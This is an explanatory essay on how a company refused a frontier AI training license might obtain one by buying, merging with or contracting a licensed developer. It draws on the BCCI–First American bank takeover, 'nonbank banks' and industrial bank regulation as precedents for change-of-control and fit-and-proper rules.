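# Buying a licensed company to avoid frontier AI licensing, and the rules that could prevent it

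## How a license can be acquired by buying the company that holds it

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. Governments already license banking, air travel, drug manufacturing and power generation. In those industries the license normally belongs to a company, so a firm that cannot get one may buy a company that has one, or take only the parts of it that matter. Banking and securities regulators have dealt with such purchases for decades, and their record is the best evidence available on how regulators might handle them under an AI licensing law.

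### Where the idea of a frontier license came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed case for such licenses. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its argument for licensing began with the problem that ordinary enforcement penalizes a violation only after it has happened, whereas a license requires the regulator's examination beforehand.

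A deployment license would work much as drug approval does, requiring the developer to show that a model met a set of safety standards before releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a license at this stage alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release, and developers use models internally and test them on small groups well before launch. Developers may also never intend some models for general release. So they suggested a further license for development, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. But they argued that licensing suited only the highest-risk activities and could burden the developers of 2023 out of proportion to the risks of their models. They also warned that regulation could strengthen the leading companies. In a footnote, they left open a choice that matters for what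 follows, saying that a government could license "either the activity or the entity".

Politicians took up the idea the same year. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on September 8, 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies developing models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit license applicants. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework also called for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries,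 but it did not address what happens when a licensed American company gets a new owner.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes what permission to train might look like, in a scheme modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. Before a training run above a large computing threshold, a developer would need a "Training Authorization" covering the model details, timeline, expected capabilities, and agreed safety and security measures. The model would then be tested against a list of requirements before release. The authorization would go to the developer but cover only one model, so the scheme is somewhere between licensing an entity and licensing an activity.

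As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. Bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of them, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime.

### What a license attaches to

A license permits a named applicant to do something that a statute otherwise forbids. The regulator grants it if the applicant meets certain conditions, and usually keeps the power to revoke it later. The applicant is normally a legal entity, which is a company or other organization that the law treats as a person, able to own property, sign contracts and pay fines. Licensing a company is practical because it outlasts its founders, keeps the records an inspector needs to see, and has money to pay a penalty. But the regulator examined a particular group of people,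 their habits and their security arrangements at the time it granted the license, and those people can change while the license still names the same company.

Under ordinary corporate law, a company and its shareholders are distinct, and a shareholder "does not own the corporation's assets", as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). In that case, farm workers had sued over their exposure to a pesticide, and two Israeli chemical companies wanted to be treated as instrumentalities of the state of Israel. Israel had owned a company that was connected to the two through a chain of majority shareholdings. The court held that this did not make Israel the owner of the two companies. Courts do sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its shareholders ("piercing the corporate veil"), but only in rare cases, such as those involving fraud.

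*Dole* was not about licenses, but its reasoning applies to them fairly plainly. If a license belongs to the company and not to its shareholders, shareholders who sell their shares do not transfer the license. A clause making the license "non-transferable" would therefore probably not stop such a sale by itself. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that Congress writes "directly or indirectly" when it wants a statute to reach through layers of companies, and that control and ownership are different concepts. So a legislature that wants to regulate who controls a license holder has to write a rule that explicitly covers control.

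American broadcasting law covers the purchase of a company that holds a license. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act, in title 47 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to transfer a station license, directly or indirectly, without the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses users of the radio spectrum. The ban includes disposing of a license "by transfer of control of any corporation holding such permit or license". The commission must find that the transfer serves the public interest, and it treats the buyer as if the buyer were applying for the license. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), assigning a license to somebody else required one form and transferring control of the corporation that held it required another, which is the same distinction the justices drew in *Dole*. The FCC warns license holders that closing a deal without its approval may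 lead to enforcement action.

### Birch and Alder

Alder and Birch are hypothetical AI developers in a country that requires a license to train frontier models. Alder has a license. The regulator refused Birch one because Birch could not show that it could protect a model from theft, and because its directors had lied about the results of safety tests. Last year Alder kept quiet about a serious incident that it should have reported. In this first version of the example, the licensing law has no provision on sales, and Birch has five ways to obtain Alder's license.

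In a share purchase, Birch buys Alder by paying Alder's shareholders for their shares. The license, the trained models, the employment contracts, the data-center leases and the unreported incident all stay with Alder. Birch gains the power to elect Alder's board, and through the board to pick its chief executive and decide what it trains next. This is a change of control, meaning a transaction after which a different person can direct the license holder. Birch still has no license and could not lawfully start a training run in its own name, but it can send its researchers, data and chips to Alder and have Alder start the run. Birch may not have to buy all the shares, since a large minority holding is often enough to direct a company whose other shareholders are many and scattered.

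When two companies merge, only one survives, and whether the license has to change hands depends on which one. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, section 259 of the Delaware Code's corporation law ends the separate existence of a company that merges into another. If Birch merges into Alder, the license holder continues to exist and takes on Birch's people and property. If Alder merges into Birch, the license has to pass to Birch. The Delaware Code (2025) may allow this, since it gives the survivor the "rights, privileges, powers and franchises" of both companies, but whether a government license counts among these depends on the law that created the license. A careful lawyer would avoid the question by making sure that Alder survived. A common method is for Birch to set up a new subsidiary and merge it into Alder, which has much the same result as a share purchase.

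The survivor of a Delaware merger also takes on the "restrictions, disabilities and duties" of each company, so it becomes responsible for Alder's unreported incident. A formal order barring Birch from training would arguably bind the survivor too, but a refusal of Birch's application probably would not.

Birch may want only the model. It could then make an asset purchase, which means buying chosen property of a company rather than the company itself. The property here would be the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run the model on suitable computers. Alder would keep its license, its staff and, as a general rule in American law, its liabilities. Because copying the weights costs almost nothing, Alder could also keep a copy, so there may be two operators of a model after the sale where the regulator examined only one. If the law covers only training, Birch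 has not broken it, because Alder did the training with permission and Birch only runs the result. If wide deployment also needs a license, Birch cannot offer the model to the public without one, but it could still use the model inside its own business.

The fourth route is a license-and-hire deal, in which Birch pays for rights to Alder's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with the AI developer Inflection in 2024. (The "license" in the name is Alder's private permission to use its intellectual property, not the government's permission to train.) Alder keeps its shareholders, its name and its government license, though it may have few people left who know how to train a model. It looks much the same on paper, but the team the regulator trusted now works for a company the regulator turned down. Birch still cannot lawfully train. It can run Alder's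 model if the law allows that, and it can apply again with better people, in which case its application might deserve to succeed.

Finally, Birch can leave Alder's ownership, property and staff alone and hire Alder to train a model to Birch's order, or to run one for Birch's customers. Alder provides only the service, plus the finished weights if the contract calls for them. A hospital that pays Alder to adapt a model for reading scans is only hiring an expert. But if Birch picks the design, the data, the size of the run and the starting date, and Alder's engineers carry out its instructions, Birch is conducting its own training project under Alder's name. A rule about shares would not cover this arrangement. The broadcasting statute is broader, covering a license "or any rights thereunder", and similar wording in an AI law would at least give a regulator a basis for arguing that the law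 applies to such a contract.

### When a purchase is evasion

None of the five routes is improper in itself. Founders and investors expect to be able to sell a young company. A license holder in financial trouble may need a richer parent to pay for its security, and a buyer that could easily get its own license evades nothing by buying one. A purchase meant to evade licensing can have the same contract as a legitimate one. Motive is also a poor guide, because Birch can want both Alder's engineers and its license, and will give only the engineers as its reason.

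A more useful test is whether the regulator would have licensed Alder if Alder had always operated the way it will after the sale. The answer depends on why the regulator refused Birch. If weak security had been the only ground, the purchase might fix the problem, provided Alder's security team stays in charge of security for the combined business. But Birch's directors were also dishonest, and the purchase doesn't fix that, because they will now direct Alder. Under this test, whether the purchase is evasion depends on the buyer and its plans, so the regulator has to examine both. It should do so before the deal closes, because nobody can reliably recover every copy of a model's weights once the buyer has them.

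### Four kinds of answer

Regulators can require approval of new owners, usually through a change-of-control review, in which the buyer must notify the regulator or get its consent before taking control. Section 310(d) is a strict rule of this type because it puts the buyer through the same test as a new applicant. Other laws treat anyone above a set level of shareholding or influence as a controller, and the regulator examines them. A change-of-control rule would stop Birch's share purchase, and also the merger if the rule is competently drafted. It would not cover a sale of weights, a license-and-hire deal or an ordinary service contract, because nobody takes control of Alder in any of these. It also depends on the regulator identifying the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or benefits from the shares, regardless of whose name they are in.

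A fit-and-proper test assesses the honesty, competence and finances of a company's owners or managers. The conditions in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework applied to programs instead, so a developer could have had excellent testing and incident-reporting procedures under that framework and still had a dishonest chief executive. If the law requires the test whenever someone takes a senior post, it can cover Birch's directors when they join Alder, even if they gained their posts without buying shares. The test is less useful against a firm whose managers are respectable as individuals but careless as a group. It also cannot cover people who give orders from outside without holding a post, unless the law defines ownership or influence broadly enough to include them.

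Successor liability is a buyer's legal responsibility for what the acquired business did before the sale. Unlike the other answers, it addresses the abuse of escaping a penalty by selling the business. After a share purchase, Alder is still liable for its unreported incident, so Birch owns a company that faces a fine. After a merger, the surviving company is liable. In an asset purchase, however, Birch can take the valuable weights and leave the regulator to collect from what remains of Alder. A law can close that gap by making the liability follow the business. Buyers then have a reason to investigate before they pay, and sellers have a reason to follow the rules, since a bad record lowers the price. But successor liability does not stop an unsuitable buyer, who would inherit no liability if Alder's record were clean.

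The remaining option is to license the activity, so that every operator needs permission, however it obtained the model. This option, from the footnote by Anderljung and colleagues, is much the best of the four against a sale of weights, because Birch could own the weights but could not run them until the regulator had examined Birch. It is weak against a share purchase, because Alder remains the operator and keeps its permission while Birch, as its owner, directs it. If each permission covered a single model, as in *Certified Safe*, Birch would get only the runs already authorized, but Alder could apply for the next one under its own name and on its own good record. Unless the law also counts whoever directs the operator as an operator, or treats a change of owner as a reason to review the permission, the regulator may never have occasion to examine Birch.

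## BCCI and First American: a bank bought through hidden owners

In August 1981 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, approved a group of mostly Middle Eastern investors as the new owners of a banking group in Washington, D.C. For three years it had been asking whether they were fronts for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a foreign bank that could not have won approval in its own name. Several of them were, and BCCI secretly controlled the banking group, later renamed First American, from 1982 until regulators forced it out in 1991. US law already required regulators to examine a buyer before such a deal closed, and they examined this one, so the case mainly shows what an examination can miss.

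In *The BCCI Affair*, Kerry and Brown (1992) reconstructed the takeover for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Most of the figures come from the Federal Reserve's (1991) charges against BCCI.

### Four stakes of just under 5 percent

BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had built the bank so that no regulator could see all of it. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers were in London. Two auditors each checked part of it. In the mid-1970s BCCI tried to buy a small New York bank through a young man whose financial statement showed $4.5 million in assets, $3 million of which was a loan from his sister. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *BCCI in the United States*, a chapter of the Kerry-Brown report, New York's banking superintendent, John Heimann, held up the application because he could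 not establish BCCI's true condition. A second attempt with another front man also failed, as did a direct appeal by Abedi.

BCCI needed better nominees, people who hold shares in their own names on behalf of someone else. In an order about one of them, the Federal Reserve (1997) concluded that BCCI apparently knew its hidden losses would come out if it applied openly. BCCI also had reason to hide because Bank of America owned about a quarter of it, and the law at the time barred Bank of America from buying banks outside California, even indirectly.

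The target was Financial General Bankshares, a holding company that owned banks in four states and Washington, D.C. Between December 1977 and February 1978, BCCI bought almost 20 percent of its voting shares in the names of four clients, each of whom received slightly less than 5 percent. A person or group that acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company has to disclose the purchase to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In January 1978 a BCCI officer, Abdus Sami, sent Abedi a telex saying they had to divide the shares among "4 persons of substance" to stay below that level, and that they had only two names so far. He added that BCCI's name should not appear as the financier of most of the purchases.

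The secret lasted about a week, until Bert Lance, a former White House budget director who was working with BCCI, told a meeting of Financial General's shareholders in February that his group held 20 percent and wanted control. Financial General sued. The SEC also sued, and settled the same day. In the settlement, the defendants admitted nothing but promised to obey the disclosure rules and to offer to buy out the other shareholders. In April a federal judge found that the buyers had probably acted as a group, and that BCCI's agents had tried to buy many more shares than Abedi had clients for at the time. The second finding is hard to explain unless BCCI was buying for itself, and it was on the public record three years before the Federal Reserve's decision.

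### The application and the assurances

In the summer of 1978, BCCI had a new company, Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH), set up in the Netherlands Antilles to take over Financial General. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 required CCAH to get the Federal Reserve's approval first. The Federal Reserve dismissed its first application in February 1979 because Maryland law prohibited hostile takeovers of Maryland banks. Financial General's managers reached an agreement with the buyers in 1980, and CCAH applied again that November.

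The new application listed 14 investors. The largest was Kamal Adham, a Saudi businessman and former intelligence chief, with 19.05 percent, so on paper nobody reached the 25 percent that counts as control under the law. The applicants told the Federal Reserve that the investors were using their own money and that BCCI would neither own shares nor lend anyone the money to buy them. Their lawyer, Robert Altman, wrote that no shareholder was acting as "an unidentified agent for another individual or organization". Heimann by then headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC withdrew its objections on the understanding that BCCI would have no role in management or financing, a commitment it called "critical, both now and in the future".

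At a hearing on April 23, 1981, Virginia's chief bank regulator, Sidney Bailey, opposed the deal because he had only the applicants' word for their intentions and could not see why mere investors would pay so much. A Federal Reserve lawyer, Robert Mannion, asked how Adham and a Kuwaiti investor, Faisal al-Fulaij, had each ended up buying the same American company on BCCI's advice without knowing about the other. Adham replied, "Such things happen in our parts of the world." Clark Clifford, a former Secretary of Defense who represented the investors alongside Altman, said that BCCI had no function of any kind in the deal. The Federal Reserve approved the application in August, and the purchase closed in April 1982. Clifford became chairman of First American, and Altman became president of its direct parent company.

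### What the nominees agreed to

BCCI lent a nominee the money for his shares and promised in a side agreement that he would never have to repay it. The nominee signed share transfer forms with the buyer's name left blank, so BCCI could transfer the shares whenever it liked. He also gave BCCI the power to vote the shares, sell them and keep the profit. BCCI promised to cover any loss and paid him a fee. These terms left him with none of the benefits or risks of ownership, although the share register listed him as the owner.

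Adham, for example, paid for his CCAH shares with Financial General shares he already held and $13.1 million in cash borrowed from BCCI. Eight months after the deal closed, BCCI bought most of these CCAH shares from him and left them in his name. When CCAH issued new shares to raise money, BCCI acquired more in Adham's name, using loans from itself or an affiliate. The seven shareholders whom the Federal Reserve later named as nominees had together taken about 56 percent of CCAH's initial shares, although the Federal Reserve charged only that BCCI owned at least 25 percent in 1982. By 1991 BCCI controlled about 60 percent. It kept the side agreements in its offices abroad, some in the private offices of Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi.

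### Discovery and penalties

BCCI's secret ownership of First American began to come out through a drug case. In September 1988 a BCCI officer told an undercover agent that BCCI owned First American and that "Those guys are just nominee shareholders", according to a transcript published by the Los Angeles Times (1991). A federal grand jury in Tampa indicted BCCI for money laundering the next month. In December, tax agents on the case told the Federal Reserve that they had information about BCCI's ownership of First American, and they met a Federal Reserve official on February 1, 1989. The agents later said they had offered him witnesses, which he denied. A week after the meeting, the Federal Reserve concluded that it had no evidence of a breach, and shortly afterwards it let First American buy another bank in Florida.

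BCCI's loan records finally settled the matter. In November 1990 the Manhattan district attorney's office told the Federal Reserve that BCCI's auditor had written a report on large loans to CCAH's shareholders, secured by their CCAH shares. A Federal Reserve examiner read the report in London on December 10, and a formal investigation followed in January. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Regulators*, another chapter of the Kerry-Brown report, puts these loans at $850 million. It adds that the Bank of England had known about their scale since the spring of 1990 and withheld the information, which delayed the investigation by about eight months.

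In March 1991 the Federal Reserve ordered BCCI to sell its CCAH shares, and on July 5 regulators in several countries shut BCCI down. On July 29 the Federal Reserve assessed a $200 million penalty and began proceedings to ban nine people from American banking for life, including Abedi and Adham. In December BCCI's liquidators agreed to a guilty plea and forfeited about $500 million in American assets. First American stayed open. Investigators found that BCCI had directed some of First American's biggest decisions, such as opening offices in New York, but found little sign that First American had done favors for BCCI or its customers.

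Clifford and Altman always maintained that BCCI had deceived them too. A New York jury acquitted Altman of criminal charges in 1993, and Clifford was too ill to stand trial. The Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of Clark M. Clifford, Robert A. Altman* (1998) sets out the civil charges, which ended in a settlement. One charge was that the two men had caused CCAH to borrow from BCCI in violation of the approval order.

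### What American law counts as control

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 and the Bank Holding Company Act determine when a regulator must review the purchase of a bank. The 1978 act covers any person, including an individual. Greenlee and Knestout (2021) list a "rent-a-bank" scheme in Texas and foreign investment in American banks among the concerns that led Congress to pass it. The act did not cover BCCI's first purchases because it applied only to deals that closed after March 9, 1979. It did not cover CCAH's application either, because it exempts deals that need approval under the Bank Holding Company Act (Federal Reserve, *Change in Bank Control*).

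Under the 1978 act, a buyer must give the federal banking agency 60 days' written notice. The U.S. Code requires the notice to name everyone "by whom or on whose behalf" the purchase is happening. It must also describe their finances, any plans to sell or merge the bank, and the source of the money, including loans and any side agreements with the lender. The agency must investigate the buyers' competence, experience, integrity and finances, and check for itself whether the information is accurate. It can extend the period by 30 days and then twice more by up to 45 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. If the agency doesn't act before the period ends, the deal may go ahead.

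The agency may refuse a purchase that would harm competition or the deposit insurance fund. It may also refuse if the buyer's finances could endanger the bank, if the buyer or the proposed managers lack competence, experience or integrity, or if the buyer withholds information. It does not have to wait for proof of harm. In *Sletteland v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1991), the D.C. Circuit read the act as allowing refusal where a purchase "shows the potential for future problems".

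Control means the power to direct a bank's management or policies, or to vote 25 percent of any class of its voting shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions requiring prior notice*, a buyer who reaches 10 percent of a class in a bank or holding company that the Federal Reserve supervises is also presumed to have control if the shares are registered with the SEC, as listed shares are, or if nobody else holds more. The buyer may contest this presumption. Britain and the European Union also start their checks at 10 percent.

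The Bank Holding Company Act applies to companies and is stricter, because the buyer needs actual approval and then comes under the Federal Reserve's continuing supervision. A few kinds of bank, notably industrial banks, fall outside it. A company has control if it holds at least 25 percent of a class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors, or has a "controlling influence" over management or policies. The last test depends on the facts of each case, and for decades investors had to negotiate with the Federal Reserve over what it meant.

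In 2020 the Federal Reserve wrote down its presumptions of control, with thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 percent of a class of voting shares, according to Shearman's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020). Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* explains that the more votes an investor has, the weaker its other ties to the bank must be to avoid this presumption. One of the nine ties covered by the rule is the amount of business between the investor and the bank. An investor with 5 percent of the votes is presumed to have control if this business reaches 10 percent of the bank's yearly revenues or expenses. The limit falls to 5 percent for an investor with 10 percent of the votes, and to 2 percent for one with 15 percent.

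Suppose Alder, the hypothetical license holder, were a bank holding company with listed shares, and Birch, which owns no banks, wanted a stake in it. At 4.9 percent, Birch needs no permission as long as it has no other hold over Alder. At 12 percent, the 1978 act's presumption of control applies, so Birch must give notice or persuade the Federal Reserve that it won't have control.

Birch also sells software to Alder, and the contract accounts for 6 percent of Alder's expenses. That would be acceptable if Birch held 8 percent of the votes, but at 12 percent the contract is over the limit, and Birch has to rebut the presumption, shrink the contract or apply for approval as a holding company. If it shrinks the contract to 4 percent of expenses, it avoids the application but still has to give the notice. If it then raises its stake to 16 percent, the contract is too large again. At 25 percent,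 Birch has control even without a contract.

Now suppose Birch stops at 4 percent and lends money to three friends, who each buy 8 percent and promise to vote as Birch tells them. Nobody on the share register has reached 10 percent, but the Code of Federal Regulations treats people who act in concert as a single buyer. It presumes they are acting in concert if they have any understanding, written or not, about buying or voting the shares. Together the four hold 28 percent, so they need clearance. The rules therefore cover BCCI's method quite well, provided the regulator finds out about the understanding.

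### Why the review failed

BCCI's arrangement was already illegal in 1982, so a lower threshold or a better definition of control would not have helped much. The regulators lacked the facts. In the Kerry-Brown report, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found it hard to see how the Federal Reserve could have proved the use of nominees when the documents were abroad and the witnesses were lying. But it also thought that the investors' contradictory stories were enough to justify a refusal. The second point seems to me more important, because a regulator does not need the proof a prosecutor needs to refuse a buyer whose account of the deal makes no sense.

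The regulators also failed to pool what they knew. In 1978 a Saudi businessman, Ghaith Pharaon, had bought the National Bank of Georgia from Lance and other shareholders. An OCC official who interviewed Pharaon thought he could be Abedi's "alter ego in the United States". The OCC still allowed the purchase, because the bank was in poor shape and might not have found another buyer. It did not pass the suspicion on. Pharaon was in fact BCCI's partner in the deal. The Federal Reserve asked the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department about CCAH's shareholders and heard nothing bad, but did not ask about BCCI, because BCCI was not formally a party to the application.

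Respectable advisers also helped BCCI. Clifford was one of the most trusted lawyers in Washington, and another adviser, Baldwin Tuttle, had been Mannion's superior at the Federal Reserve. At the hearing, Clifford hinted that refusal would amount to prejudice against Arabs. That worry was not absurd, since a regulator that refuses foreign buyers on vague suspicion will turn away honest ones, but the grounds for suspicion here were quite specific.

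The approval was also loosely drafted. The OCC had wanted BCCI kept out permanently, but the Federal Reserve never clearly said that the ban on BCCI's loans would continue after the purchase. It also let BCCI serve as the shareholders' investment adviser, which gave BCCI an innocent explanation for almost any contact with First American. For most of the 1980s, nobody checked whether the assurances still held. When the Federal Reserve looked into it in early 1989, it asked First American's own managers and lawyers, who assured it that nothing had changed.

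### Checks for hidden owners since 1991

Congress responded in December 1991 with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Until then, a foreign bank could open American branches with only a state's permission, and BCCI had done so in several cities. The act required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval for new branches and gave the Federal Reserve the power to examine and close them. It also required the Federal Reserve to reject a foreign bank's application to buy an American bank unless a home regulator supervised all of the foreign bank's business. BCCI would have failed that test, but it had already given up on applying openly to buy American banks.

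The act's rule on loans comes closer to what BCCI did. Under the current U.S. Code, a foreign bank must report to the American regulator within 30 days once loans from it and its affiliates are secured by 25 percent or more of a class of an American bank's shares. The rule covers loans to people who buy at about the same time on similar terms, even if they claim not to know each other. A dishonest bank might not file the report, but the regulator can then penalize the failure without proving who really controls the shares. The rule has an exception for borrowers who have been the registered owners for at least a year. BCCI kept lending to its nominees for years after the purchase, so the exception might have covered much of that lending.

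In 2026 the main check is still the regulator's own investigation. It can demand documents and sworn testimony, ask state regulators and the public for their views, and trace the purchase money. If the regulator later discovers a hidden buyer, it can ask a court to order a sale of the shares. These powers are weakest when the records are in another country.

A government list of beneficial owners would let regulators check a buyer's statements, and the United States briefly moved toward one. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2024, required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the network issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they could leave out American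 owners. Under that rule, a buyer can hold shares through a new Delaware company without telling the Treasury who owns or controls it. The buyer of a bank must still name the real owners in its notice to the banking regulator, but the regulator has one less way to check that those names are correct.

The auditor's report on the loans exposed BCCI. The list probably would not have, because BCCI's nominees were willing to lie to regulators in person and could have lied on a form. A regulator looking for a hidden owner should therefore ask for the lender's records as well as the shareholder's, and ask again after the deal closes.

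## Industrial banks: buying a charter that the main law exempts

BCCI had to hide because the Bank Holding Company Act covered the banks it wanted. In the 1980s, manufacturers and retailers openly avoided the same act. The act applies only to a company that controls a "bank" as the act defines the word, so a firm could avoid it by owning an institution that did most of what a bank does but did not meet the definition.

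With some exceptions, the act bars a bank holding company from owning businesses outside finance, so a furniture chain that bought an ordinary bank would have had to stop selling furniture.

### Nonbank banks

The original 1956 definition covered almost every institution with a bank charter, including small lenders called industrial banks that the Federal Reserve saw no reason to cover. In 1966 Congress narrowed it to institutions whose depositors had "a legal right to withdraw on demand". In 1970 Congress narrowed it again, to those that also made commercial loans (loans to businesses). Each change removed institutions that posed little danger, but together they let a bank avoid the act by giving up either demand deposits or commercial loans.

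In August 1980 the OCC let Gulf and Western, a conglomerate, buy Fidelity National Bank, which had disposed of its commercial loans and promised to make no more. The Federal Reserve concluded the following March that Fidelity was therefore not a bank under the act, according to *Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986), a GAO fact sheet. Fidelity kept its national bank charter and could still offer checking accounts. A California furniture company and the securities firm Dreyfus soon got permission for similar "nonbank banks". The Los Angeles Times (1986) named Merrill Lynch and J.C. Penney among the firms entering the business.

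A firm that wanted to lend to businesses could give up ordinary checking accounts instead and offer NOW (negotiable order of withdrawal) accounts. Customers can write checks on these accounts but have no legal right to withdraw on demand, because the bank can require notice, though it seldom does. NOW accounts grew from 10 percent of checking-type deposits in early 1981 to 26 percent in January 1985, so a bank gave up less each year by not offering ordinary checking accounts.

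Ordinary bank holding companies then saw a way to expand across state lines, which the act restricted. In March 1984 the Federal Reserve allowed U.S. Trust, a New York company, to take deposits and make consumer loans through a Florida subsidiary. The OCC had received 53 applications for national nonbank banks before April 1984. It received 388 in the next fourteen months, and GAO found that bank holding companies had filed 348 of them. The OCC twice stopped granting charters to give Congress time to act, and resumed when Congress did not.

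### The Dimension decision

The Federal Reserve tried to close the gap itself in 1984. Its rule treated a deposit as payable on demand if the bank paid it on demand "as a matter of practice", and it counted purchases of short-term corporate debt as commercial loans. Dimension Financial, which had applied to open 31 limited-service banks in 25 states, was among the firms that sued. The firms won at the Supreme Court in January 1986 (*Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial*).

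Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for all eight justices who took part, accepted that NOW accounts generally serve the same purpose as checking accounts, and that there was much to be said for regulating firms that offer the equivalent of banking. But Congress had written "legal right", and the Federal Reserve could not read those words to cover a customary practice. The Federal Reserve also relied on its power to issue rules that "prevent evasions" of the act. Burger replied in a footnote that this power let it police within the act's boundaries but did not let it extend them.

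An appeals court had blocked U.S. Trust's Florida plan because it violated the act's policy, even though it complied with the wording. After *Dimension*, Judge Brown wrote that the Supreme Court's decision "squarely rejects the reasoning" of that ruling, and the court let the plan go ahead.

*Dimension* suggests that a general ban on evasion works against a buyer like BCCI, which was covered by the law and hid that fact. The ban helps a regulator much less against a company that has honestly arranged its business to fall outside the law, so it is a weaker remedy for unforeseen loopholes than it can appear.

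### What Congress closed and what it left open

The Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987 redefined "bank" to include any institution with federally insured deposits, so an institution could no longer avoid the definition by giving up commercial loans or checking accounts. But the act exempted several types of institution, including credit card banks and industrial banks. The main account of what followed is the long history in *Parent Companies of Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies* (2021), a rule from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The FDIC found no explanation for the industrial bank exemption in the legislative record. The Senate bill included the exemption, the House bill did not, and the House agreed to include it.

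Industrial banks, also called industrial loan companies, began in the early 1900s as small state-chartered lenders to industrial workers. By 1987 they could get federal deposit insurance, and the states gradually gave them nearly the same lending powers as commercial banks. To qualify for the exemption, an industrial bank needs a charter from one of the few states that required deposit insurance by law as of March 5, 1987. Five states had such banks in 2021, and Utah had the most. The bank must also meet at least one of three conditions: it takes no demand deposits, it has less than $100 million in assets, or it has had the same owner since before August 10, 1987.

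Only an existing owner can use the last of these conditions. But any buyer can own a bank that does not accept demand deposits, and such a bank may still offer NOW accounts, which are a substitute for checking accounts. Congress had thus closed the gap at issue in *Dimension* but left NOW accounts available through another charter. It had also limited which states could issue exempt charters, but not how many they could issue.

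Industrial banks' assets grew from $4.2 billion in 1987 to $213 billion in 2006. Much of the growth came from securities firms, which moved their customers' idle cash into insured accounts, and from American Express, which moved its card business from a Delaware credit card bank to its industrial bank in Utah. BMW, Target and Harley-Davidson also formed or bought industrial banks.

### Walmart and Home Depot

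Walmart applied for deposit insurance for a new industrial bank in 2005. The FDIC received more than 13,800 letters, most of them opposed, and held three days of hearings. In 2006 Home Depot tried to buy an existing industrial bank, EnerBank of Utah, and gave the FDIC notice of a change of control. The FDIC received about 830 letters in response, nearly all opposed.

Home Depot's notice shows the limits of reviewing buyers. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, the FDIC could ask whether Home Depot was competent, honest and solvent, and it probably was. Many critics objected that a retailer should not own a bank at all, but Congress had expressly allowed that, so the FDIC had no clear ground for refusing Home Depot just because it was a retailer.

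So in July 2006 the FDIC suspended action on all industrial bank applications and change-of-control notices for six months, and it then extended the suspension for another year for commercial buyers. Walmart and Home Depot both withdrew their filings. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed a three-year moratorium on approvals for commercial firms, which expired in July 2013 without further action by Congress.

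Both moratoriums covered purchases as well as new charters. If they had stopped only new charters, a company like Walmart would have had a strong reason to buy an existing bank, and the owners of such banks could have charged more for them.

### The FDIC's rule for parent companies

The FDIC's Part 354 rule took effect on April 1, 2021. It applies when an industrial bank gets a parent company that the Federal Reserve does not supervise, whether through a new charter, a purchase or a merger. The FDIC will not approve the deal until the parent signs an agreement.

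The parent must report to the FDIC every year on itself and its subsidiaries, let the FDIC examine them, and keep whatever records the FDIC needs. It must have an independent auditor check the bank annually and must keep the bank's capital and liquidity at the levels the FDIC sets. It must hold fewer than half the seats on the bank's board; the FDIC first proposed a limit of a quarter. The FDIC can also require a plan for selling or closing the bank without a government takeover, and can require an individual who controls the parent to sign the agreement.

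The bank needs the FDIC's approval before it makes a major change to its business plan or buys important services from its parent. For the first three years, it also needs approval for new directors and senior executives. These terms cover ways of directing a bank that its share register would not show. But Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) points out that the rule does not restrict what other businesses the parent may run. The rule also does not set capital standards for the parent's whole group.

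Part 354 generally does not apply to industrial banks that already had such parents when it took effect. But if a new parent buys one of these banks, the rule applies to both.

### New charters since 2020

The FDIC approved no new industrial banks between 2008 and 2020. In 2020 it approved two, for the payments company Square and the student loan company Nelnet. It approved another in 2024 and four more in the first half of 2026, for Ford, General Motors, Edward Jones and Stellantis. General Motors first applied in December 2020, withdrew in June 2024 and refiled in January 2025, according to S&P Global.

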